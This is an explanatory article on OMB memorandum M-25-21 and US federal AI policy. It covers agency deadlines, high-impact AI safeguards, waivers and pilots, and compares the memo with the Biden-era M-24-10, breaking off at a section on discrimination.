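# OMB Memo M-25-21 and the Trump administration's policy on federal use of AI

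## What is M-25-21, and how does it push agencies to use AI?

M-25-21 sets the rules for how US federal agencies adopt and manage artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management, issued the memorandum in April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, and was still in force in August 2026. Much of it is meant to speed up adoption. Agencies must appoint officials to promote AI, publish plans for using it, share the software they build and remove internal rules that slow its use. The rest sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

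Russell Vought, the director of OMB, signed the memorandum on April 3, 2025, and it became public on April 7. Its full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

### Legal standing and origins

An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the director of OMB to the heads of agencies. It carries weight inside the executive branch because agency heads answer to the president and OMB reviews their budgets. It has little force elsewhere, and Vought states in a footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an agency skipped a test that M-25-21 requires and its software wrongly flagged someone for benefits fraud, that person could not sue to enforce the memorandum. They would need to rely on another law, such as a privacy or civil rights statute. Enforcement is mostly left to OMB, which can demand paperwork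 and reports from the agency.

A new director can also withdraw such a memorandum at will, and M-25-21 rescinds M-24-10 in a single sentence. But the director must still issue some guidance on agencies' use of AI, because Congress has required OMB to do so.

That requirement comes from the AI in Government Act of 2020, one of four legal foundations that Vought lists, three of which predate the second Trump administration. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set principles for trustworthy federal AI and told agencies to start listing how they used it. The AI in Government Act followed later that month. In 2022 the Advancing American AI Act made the list a statutory requirement, and agencies still publish it as the AI use case inventory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then called for fuller rules, which OMB issued in March 2024 as M-24-10.

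Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the fourth basis Vought cites for M-25-21. It gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on purchasing, and OMB took 70. Much of M-25-21's structure therefore predates it, and OMB had no authority to remove some of it, including the inventory.

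### Which agencies and which AI

The memorandum binds every executive department and agency, including independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. The statutory definition of "agency" excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the local governments of Washington, D.C., and the US territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors run. The last exclusion matters because it covers laboratories that do national defense research, such as Los Alamos.

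The memo defines AI broadly, covering all kinds of machine learning and generative AI. Vought specifies that no system is too simple to count, so a small statistical model that scores applications qualifies, as a chatbot does. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The memo's requirements apply to the AI function itself, not to the whole computer system around it.

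Four kinds of activity are out of scope:

- regulation of how people outside government use AI;
- examination of an AI product because its maker is the target of an enforcement or national security action;
- development of general standards and tests for AI;
- basic and applied research, unless the aim is to build an application for an agency.

The second exclusion applies when an agency investigates whether an AI tool breaks the law, but not when the agency uses the same tool to investigate someone else.

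M-25-21's largest exclusion is for AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category for computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and the like. For these, Vought points agencies to other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The White House has since added to those policies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 pressed national security agencies to move faster on AI and to work more closely with AI companies.

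This exclusion applies to particular systems, so the Department of Defense as a whole is not exempt. The department must name a Chief AI Officer and apply the safeguards to high-impact AI in systems the exclusion does not cover, but it need not publish an AI strategy or inventory its individual uses. Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption, which also frees them from the high-impact safeguards, though OMB encourages them to adopt those. Some intelligence offices, such as the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, are part of civilian departments.

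### The adoption orders

Vought set most of the deadlines as a number of days after April 3, 2025. Several apply only to the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the cabinet departments.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (June 2, 2025) | Every agency | Name a Chief AI Officer |
| 90 days (July 2, 2025) | The 24 large agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
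| 90 days (July 2, 2025) | OMB | Convene a Chief AI Officer Council |
| 180 days (September 30, 2025) | The 24 large agencies, except Defense | Publish an AI strategy |
| 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it uses no AI and expects to use none |
| 270 days (December 29, 2025) | Every agency | Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy; write a generative AI policy |
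| 365 days (April 3, 2026) | Every agency, except intelligence | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI |
| Every year | Every agency, except Defense and intelligence | Publish an AI use case inventory |

Most of this depends on the Chief AI Officer (CAIO). In a large agency, the CAIO must hold a senior executive post. In a small one, the CAIO must be at least grade 14 on the civil service's 15-grade General Schedule. Agencies may give the title to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The CAIO promotes adoption, advises the agency head on AI and helps plan spending on it, but also oversees compliance with the safeguards and can exempt a high-impact use from them.

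The governance board ranks above the CAIO. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, the CAIO is vice-chair, and its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights, among others. An agency can use an existing committee as its board. The Chief AI Officer Council coordinates between agencies. OMB chairs the council, which expires five years after the memorandum's date unless the director extends it.

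The two documents due at 180 days are an AI strategy and a compliance plan. In the strategy, the agency lists its most important current and planned uses of AI, assesses how ready it is to do more, and explains how it will get the computing infrastructure, data and staff it needs. In the compliance plan, it explains how it will bring itself into line with M-25-21. The generative AI policy is less clearly required than either. In the body of the memorandum, Vought writes that agencies "should" develop one, where most of the other orders use "must", although the closing table of required actions lists it with a deadline like the rest.

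Two further requirements are meant to save money. Agencies must share their custom-developed AI code with the rest of the government while it is in active use, including models and their weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Where practicable, they must also publish the code as open-source software. The exceptions are broad. An agency can withhold code if a law or contract restricts sharing it, or if release would create an identifiable risk to security, privacy, rights or safety, or put the agency's operations at risk. The requirements also have little effect on commercial chatbots, because "custom-developed" code broadly means code that the government wrote or paid others to write, and an agency that subscribes to a commercial model never receives its weights.

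The memorandum also encourages agencies to buy American AI. Vought calls it US policy "to maximize the use of AI products and services" developed and produced in the United States. In practice this is a preference, because the operative sentence says agencies "should" invest in the American AI marketplace, and the memorandum doesn't ban foreign products or define which products count as American.

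The memo's rule on who can approve an AI use may affect the pace of adoption more than any of its other requirements. Agencies must enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, reduce and accept the risks of an AI use. Accepting a risk means taking responsibility for going ahead despite it. OMB encourages agencies to give this power to whoever is accountable for the program's results, so the manager of a claims office might approve a tool for sorting claims without asking headquarters. The argument for this is that the manager knows the work and will have to deal with any failure, but a manager who wants the tool may also accept its risks too readily. As a partial check on high-impact uses, someone in the agency who took no part in development must review the impact assessment before the official accepts the risk.

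### The administration's case for speed

The administration argues that federal agencies have fallen behind in adopting AI, mainly because of their own procedures. In the White House announcement of the memorandum, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer attributed "a widening gap in adopting AI" largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker, then principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the new policies would make agencies more efficient and cost-effective. She also tied them to American leadership in AI, which she said "starts with utilizing these emerging technologies within the Federal Government".

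Vought makes the same case in the memorandum and tells agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation". Clear rules and named decision-makers should let staff act sooner, because they know what they are allowed to do. He objects to duplicated and disproportionate process, but he still requires safeguards. Rapid innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people", he writes, and agencies must stop using high-impact AI if they cannot control its risks.

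This is plausible, and people who have tried to buy software for a government office may well recognize it, but it is only an assertion. In the announcement, neither Barbaccia nor Parker gave a figure for the gap, and Vought offers no example of a useful AI project that the earlier rules blocked.

### The wider adoption policy

M-25-21 came out alongside a companion memorandum, M-25-22, which governs how agencies buy AI and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. M-25-22 covers the preference for American AI, competition between vendors, and the government's rights over its own data. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which went further on adoption. Agencies were to make the most advanced language models available to every employee whose work could benefit from them.

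The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services on behalf of other agencies, has arranged much of their access to AI. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies, initially for free. It has also negotiated government-wide prices through its OneGov program, some close to zero. Google's offer in the autumn of 2026 was 47 cents per agency for its Gemini models, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). These introductory deals are now running out, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved to charging by use, which makes an agency's bill harder to predict.

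A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB told agencies how to apply the order in M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025, in the White House list of memoranda.

In February 2026 Trump ordered all agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over the designation. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds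 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Regardless of the formal status of Trump's wider order, civilian agencies can buy Claude. FedScoop reported that on October 27, while the dispute with the Pentagon continued, GSA announced an expanded agreement that includes a 40% discount.

The newest part of the policy is a contract clause, which, unlike a memorandum to agencies, can impose duties on the companies that sell to them. GSA drafted the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in February and revised it after two rounds of public comment. At the end of September, GSA issued the revised clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

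Will (2026) sets out the main terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Vendors have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias, weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes it perform worse. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend its use at any time.

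The final version of GSA's AI clause gave vendors some of what they asked for. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all raised serious objections to the revised draft over the summer, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and in the final version the only subcontractors covered are those that handle government data. GSA also cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", though vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request.

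The reaction to the final text was qualified relief. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Ross Nodurft, who directs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said he saw "many improvements" but also "several areas that could hamper technology companies" that want government business. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to testing models for bias, but she worried that the government could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" as a pretext for refusing to work with a company whose model's answers it disliked.

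## Which uses count as high-impact, and what must agencies do about them?

Most of M-25-21's safeguards apply only to AI that meets its definition of high-impact. Agencies that use such AI must carry out seven minimum practices, from testing the system before launch to hearing appeals from people it affects. They don't have to follow these practices for other AI, but they must still obey privacy, civil rights and other laws. The single high-impact category replaces the separate rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories in the Biden-era M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

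### The definition

Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or acting, and if what the agency decides or does has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization;
- a person's or organization's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
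- a person's or organization's access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, such as high-value property and classified information.

An agency must therefore classify a use by what the decision affects and how far the decision rests on the AI's output. Because Vought joins the four adjectives with "or", a decision with no legal force can still qualify if its effect is significant. Effects on organizations also count, so a tool that screens a company's loan application can be high-impact.

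Vought never defines "principal basis", so it is harder to say how far a decision must rest on the output. He writes "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", which suggests that a decision can have more than one, and that an output can qualify without being the only reason for it. But a footnote confirms that AI can be part of the process behind a sensitive decision without being high-impact, if the decision does not actually rest on its output. Vought gives no example of either situation and no measure, such as how often staff depart from the AI's recommendations.

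Vought writes that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Human approval may be little more than a formality when an official approves hundreds of recommendations a day. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, later took a similar position on hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) told agencies to identify what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision.

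The definition also leaves out some risks that OMB recognizes. Near the end of the memorandum, Vought's list of ways AI can cause harm includes cases where it "merely informs" a decision or silently declines to act. If the AI's output in such a case is not a principal basis for a decision or action, the agency does not have to apply the minimum practices.

### The 15 presumed categories

To make classification easier, OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some entries cover a dozen technologies. These five account for many of the uses that members of the public and federal employees are likely to encounter:

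- Law enforcement: identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces, fingerprints or gait, monitoring social media, and informing decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.
- Immigration: assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the United States, including in asylum and detention cases.
- Benefits: deciding who gets critical services such as loans and public housing, checking whether people remain eligible, detecting fraud and setting penalties.
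- Health care: diagnosing and treating patients, running the medically relevant functions of devices, and allocating care under public insurance.
- Federal employment: screening applicants, hiring, setting pay, promoting and dismissing staff.

Several of the others concern physical danger, such as robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone, or the handling of hazardous chemicals. Less obvious uses on the list include AI that hides protected speech or limits its reach, and AI translation when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. A translation tool used in an asylum interview would presumably qualify, even though it doesn't make the decision.

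A use that is not on the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition, and an agency can document that a listed use does not meet the definition.

The memo is ambiguous about when the presumption applies. In the sentence that introduces the list, Vought applies the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this means that an agency must first decide whether the output is a principal basis. An agency that decided it was not could then conclude that it owed nobody an explanation. The other reading is that a use on the list is presumed high-impact from the start, and an agency that disagrees must say why in writing. This is the better reading, because the presumption would otherwise have very little effect, and because the footnote on principal basis refers to uses that fall in "high-impact categories" but fail the test. Kupor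 also treats résumé screening as presumed high-impact before asking whether its output is a principal basis.

### The seven minimum practices

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Testing should reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency that buys AI may have no access to the model, code or data. It must still test the system, which it can do by sending queries and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second method requires trusting the vendor to run the test properly. M-25-21 sets no minimum score, so a system with a high error rate does not fail automatically.

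The impact assessment is the most detailed of the seven practices. It must cover:

1. the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the job now;
2. the quality of the data, and whether the data and the model suit the purpose, including what the data contain about legally protected groups where that applies;
3. the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with any plans to reduce harm;
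4. a schedule for reassessing the system, including after significant modifications;
5. the costs and any expected savings;
6. the results of a review by someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system;
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The reviewer looks for gaps and concerns, and the agency must keep the reviewer's comments on file and show them to the person who signs. The reviewer has no veto, so the signer can go ahead despite a serious warning. The file would then contain both the warning and the name of the person who overrode it, which gives the signer a reason to be careful if someone eventually reads the file.

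The public may never see agencies' assessments of high-impact uses, because M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires each agency to answer questions in its inventory about every fully deployed high-impact use. Most are multiple-choice, such as whether the agency has tested the AI, but one requires a written account of the potential impacts.

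Once a system is running, the agency must monitor it through testing and periodic human review, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the AI, the data or the circumstances of use, as well as effects that may violate privacy or civil rights laws. For example, a model trained on old claims may work badly after benefit rules change, even if the software stays the same.

Agencies must give the people who operate the system "sufficient and periodic" training in how to interpret its output and manage its risks. Vought recommends but does not require that the training be specific to the system and how staff use it. The agency decides how often to hold it.

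Agencies must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", along with a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. The fail-safe is mandatory only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", which might allow an agency to cite its current practices as a reason not to add one. There is a good argument for some flexibility. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, and could not do so if it had to wait for a person's approval.

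Appeals probably matter most to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. Agencies must give them a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". An agency can extend an existing appeals process, and it should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people who appeal. M-25-21 does not specify when an appeal would be inappropriate or how quick a timely review must be. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that AI played a part in a decision about them, and someone who doesn't know that may not think to ask for a human review.

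Finally, agencies must let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate", and must use it when making decisions about the AI. Vought recommends usability tests, customer surveys, public hearings and requests for comment, among other methods, and an agency can choose a simple feedback form over a hearing.

Some of these qualifiers are hard to avoid because the same seven practices have to cover a parole assessment, a robotic arm and a medical scanner. A rule strict enough for one could be excessive for another. Vought also tells agencies to keep risk management proportionate to the expected risk. But the agency that wants to use the AI also decides what is feasible, practicable or appropriate, with OMB as the main outside check.

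### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices for their high-impact uses. OMB can request this documentation at any time, including during accountability reviews and through the annual inventory. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply. The deadline took effect as scheduled, but FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* found that not every agency was ready.

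A benefits office that missed the deadline would have to turn off its scoring model but could keep processing claims by hand. The word "safely" gives agencies some leeway, because switching off a system that controls physical equipment could itself be dangerous. Vought does not say how long a safe shutdown may take.

### Determinations, waivers and pilots

An agency may skip some or all of the practices if it determines that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition, obtains a waiver, or runs the use as a pilot.

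| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO in writing | The CAIO, who cannot delegate the decision | The CAIO, who certifies that the pilot may go ahead |
| What the agency can skip | All seven practices | The practices that the waiver names | All seven, except where applying them is practicable |
| What OMB receives | The determination, at least on request | A report within 30 days | An inventory entry |
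| What the public must be able to see | A summary and justification | A summary and justification | An inventory entry, unless the agency has legal grounds to withhold it |

A determination that a use is not high-impact removes the most safeguards for the least effort. The official must notify the CAIO but does not need the CAIO's approval, although the CAIO can declare the use high-impact at any time. The memorandum is inconsistent about how OMB receives these determinations. The main text requires CAIOs to provide them "upon request", while the closing table of actions requires agencies to report them to OMB directly.

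Publication is also less certain than the memorandum suggests. Vought requires agencies to publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with reasons, to the extent that law and government policy allow. An agency with none must say so publicly. Vought also promised detailed instructions for the summaries. OMB's 2025 reporting guidance provides them for waivers, which agencies had to summarize on their websites by April 3, 2026, but doesn't cover how to publish determinations. Its list of inventory fields includes a question on whether each use is high-impact, but no field for the reasoning. Unless an agency publishes a separate summary, outsiders can see that it answered no but not why.

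Waivers come with more conditions. The CAIO must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply to a tool for spotting contaminated food, if months of public consultation would delay its use and leave people exposed. The second leaves more room for interpretation, because M-25-21 defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical".

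The CAIO must certify each year that a waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. OMB does not have to approve the waiver, and M-25-21 does not limit how many practices a single waiver can cover or how many times the CAIO can renew it. An agency that keeps a use out of its public inventory must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

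Pilots are exempt if they meet four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the CAIO has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, "when possible";
- the agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

The exemption makes sense in principle, since an agency may need to try a tool to learn much about its real-world effects. But M-25-21 sets no maximum length or number of participants, so a pilot could affect many people for a long time before anyone had clear grounds to object. It also does not require agencies to publish the CAIO's certification. Agencies must list pilots in their inventories, as OMB instructed for 2025, but they have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact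 uses.

### A hypothetical example: flagging benefit claims

An agency that pays a monthly benefit might use a machine learning model to flag claims that resemble past fraud. Fraud detection in government services is one of the listed uses, so the agency should start by presuming the model is high-impact.

If a flag suspends payment automatically and nobody looks at the claim until the claimant complains, the use is clearly high-impact. The flag is the only basis for the suspension, and losing a month's payment materially affects the claimant's access to a government program. The agency must carry out all seven practices unless the CAIO waives some of them or certifies the use as a pilot.

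M-25-21 is less clear about how well the model has to perform. Say the agency tests it on 100,000 past claims, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. The model flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 honest ones, or 1,980. More than two-thirds of the suspended payments would then belong to honest people. The agency would have to consider this in its impact assessment, and an official would have to accept the risk by signing. M-25-21 does not forbid the official to sign. It also leaves open whether the agency must restore payments while a claimant appeals.

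Suppose payments continue after a flag, and a caseworker investigates before deciding whether to stop them. The caseworker's involvement does not by itself exempt the model, so the agency has to look at what the caseworker does. If the caseworker spends two minutes on each file and confirms nearly every flag, the flag is still a principal basis for the decision, and the use is high-impact. If the caseworker checks pay records, speaks to the claimant and often clears the claim, the agency has a good argument that the decision rests on the evidence and the flag only determined which file to open.

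Many offices would fall in between. A caseworker might check some records but see the model's score first and find it hard to ignore. Vought gives no way to decide how much independent work is enough, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same office.

Even if the flag is not a principal basis for stopping payment, it may be the only reason the agency investigated this claimant and not another. An investigation that involves searching bank records or questioning an employer could have a significant effect on the claimant's privacy, which would make the use high-impact whatever the caseworker later decides. A simple check of the agency's own files probably would not have that effect. Vought does not say whether selecting someone for investigation counts as a "decision or action."

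If the agency concludes that the flag is not a principal basis, it must document the determination and publish a summary. It then has no duty under M-25-21 to test the model, monitor its errors or offer claimants a human review. A similar disagreement has already come up at the Small Business Administration, where managers said a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact and the agency's inspector general thought it was (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

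## What changed from the Biden memo, and how did critics and industry respond?

M-25-21 keeps most of the structure of the Biden-era M-24-10. Agencies still need Chief AI Officers, governance boards and public inventories, and they must still apply minimum practices to their riskiest AI or stop using it. The new memo mainly removes protections for people affected by agency decisions. Agencies no longer have to tell them that AI was involved, offer them a human alternative, or test whether a system works worse for some demographic groups. The memo also makes it easier for an agency to conclude that a use needs no safeguards, a change that drew less comment than the loss of those protections.

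### The two texts compared

Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, issued M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. Biden's executive order had told OMB to draw partly on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House white paper whose principles included notice, protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025), Friedler and Selbst trace some passages of M-24-10 to the white paper almost word for word. Sorelle Friedler worked on both documents in the Biden White House, so she knows the history well but is not a neutral judge of M-25-21.

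One analysis put M-24-10 at about 14,700 words and M-25-21 at about 9,700, and cautioned that after so much trimming it is often hard to tell a change of policy from an edit. The number of minimum practices fell from 15 to seven, but this exaggerates the cut because the new memo merged several of them. Independent evaluation, for example, is now part of the impact assessment.

| Provision | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Change |
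|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Merged |
| Presumed uses | 28 entries; AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes | 15 entries; AI that is a principal basis for a decision or action | Loosened |
| Determinations | CAIO decides, after a risk assessment, and tells OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official notifies the CAIO; OMB can request a copy | Loosened |
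| Impact assessment | Weighs benefits against risks | Covers impacts and costs; an official signs to accept the risk | Kept, without the weighing rule |
| Independent review | Reviewer checks that the AI works and that benefits outweigh risks | Reviewer notes concerns for the official who signs | Loosened |
| Discrimination testing | Agency compares performance across demographic groups | No separate test; agency documents civil rights impacts | Mostly dropped |
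| Notice to affected people | When they use an AI-reliant service likely to affect them, and after an adverse decision | None | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" | Dropped |
| Appeals | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
| Public consultation | Agency consults affected communities | Agency offers a way to submit feedback, where appropriate | Loosened |
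| Waivers | Two grounds; CAIO decides | Same grounds; CAIO decides | Kept |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on four conditions | Added |
| Compliance date | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 | Delayed |

### Which uses count

OMB had already used the "principal basis" test in M-24-10 to define both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and had told agencies to look to it when they classified a use. Vought's definition of high-impact AI is slightly broader in one respect, because it doesn't require the AI to contribute to a decision about a specific person or organization, as the definition of rights-impacting AI did. A model that chooses which districts get more inspections might therefore qualify more easily now. The new definition is narrower in another respect, since significant harm to the climate or environment no longer counts by itself.

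The larger change is in the lists of presumed uses. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered AI that an agency used, or expected to use, to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, which is a much easier test to meet than principal basis. In the earlier example, even if caseworkers check each of the fraud model's flags carefully, a flag clearly influences what happens to the claim. M-24-10 would therefore have presumed the model rights-impacting, and the agency would have had to justify any exemption. Under M-25-21, the agency can argue that the flag is not a principal basis and, if it reads the presumption literally, that it owes no explanation.

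Agencies that do explain their determinations also face less scrutiny than before. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make a determination, and the CAIO had to document a risk assessment of the particular system, report to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the determination was still valid. M-25-21 replaced these steps with written notice to the CAIO from another official. The underlying definition has barely changed, so a conscientious agency might reach the same answer under either memo, but an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards now has to persuade fewer people.

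Vought also shortened the lists, dropping entries such as election infrastructure, emotion detection, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, school surveillance and admissions, tenant screening, and recommendations about child custody. Agencies no longer have to presume that these uses are high-impact, but the uses can still qualify if they meet the general definition, which mentions access to education and housing. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), Manoj Saxena, chair of the Responsible AI Institute, welcomed the new memos overall but called the omission of likeness copying "a missed opportunity."

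M-25-21 broadened a few entries in the list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact. M-24-10 presumed that live AI interpretation was rights-impacting only if no competent interpreter was present, and M-25-21 dropped that condition. It also expanded the list to cover reassigning federal workers to new tasks or teams.

### Waivers, pilots and the deadline

M-25-21 and Biden's M-24-10 both allow a waiver where following a practice would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment, and both forbid the CAIO to delegate the decision. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes M-25-21's standard as "broader, more permissive" than Biden's because of the impediment ground, which M-24-10 states in the same words. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) makes the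 opposite error and presents public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, although M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary and justification of each one.

Langevin is right that the pilot exemption is new. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards. But it excused agencies from the practices only when they were evaluating a product they might buy or testing a system in order to comply.

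M-25-21 also gave agencies more time. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* noted that agencies were supposed to have stopped non-compliant uses in December 2024. The new memo gave them until April 2026 to document their compliance, four months longer than the maximum extension allowed under M-24-10.

Agencies did not always do careful work under M-24-10's stricter text, though it was in force for only four months after its deadline. Friedler and Selbst found that in the 2024 inventories, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses that affected rights or safety and had extensions for almost all of them. The evaluations it had finished were extensive and thoughtful. The Department of Justice reported 140 such uses and took no extensions, but it answered "None" for the key risks of every system it had to assess. One of these systems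 was ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots and has well-known accuracy problems.

### What the civil rights coalition asked for

On March 6, 2025, four weeks before Vought signed M-25-21, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 12 other groups wrote to him asking that OMB's revision keep the inventories, related transparency rules, and minimum practices (ACLU, 2025). The groups presented these as Trump's own policies, quoting his first-term order telling agencies to seek uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks."

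The coalition got the general framework it wanted. M-25-21 kept the inventories, which Congress had already required, as well as testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human review and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not comply. The coalition did less well on the details. Of the eight presumed uses the letter singled out, three are still on the list: limits on protected speech, law enforcement risk assessments and facial recognition, and employment decisions, though the last now covers only federal jobs. Four were removed, and the eighth, screening people for mortgages and apartments, is covered only in part, by an entry on federal loans and public housing.

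A second letter of the same date focused on the inventories. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), 17 organizations, including Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), asked OMB to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. They noted that agencies had disclosed more than 1,700 uses in 2024, triple the previous year's total, and argued that the lists help companies see what the government might buy. M-25-21 left the level of detail to later instructions, which kept specific questions about deployed high-impact uses.

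The coalition's clearest defeat was over notice. It had based its argument on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a chance to object before it takes something from them. M-25-21 keeps the chance to object but drops the notice requirement in M-24-10. Under that memo, agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. One of its examples was "deeming a transaction fraudulent," so a claimant whose benefits stopped because of a fraud flag would have learned about the flag. Other laws may still require the agency to explain the suspension, though not necessarily to mention AI.

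When the memo came out, the ACLU credited the administration with keeping "several critical safeguards," but its main criticism was that the loss of express notice weakened transparency for people affected by automated decisions.

Losing the opt-out mattered less than it may appear, because M-24-10 had already limited it. That memo required an opt-out only where practicable, and exempted AI used solely to detect fraud, investigate crimes or deal with cybersecurity incidents. The claimant in the fraud example could not have insisted on a human alternative under either memo. A CAIO could also waive the requirement if it would impose "undue hardship" on the agency.

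The coalition also wanted OMB to keep the rule that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh the risks," but Vought cut it. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, and Trump's first-term order remains in force, but the impact assessment no longer has to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Langevin describes the new assessment as a "benefit-and-risk tradeoff model," but that description seems to fit M-24-10 better, since it had the explicit rule for making the tradeoff. She is right that M-25-21 adds a signature, but the memo sets no standard for the signer's decision.

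### Discrimination

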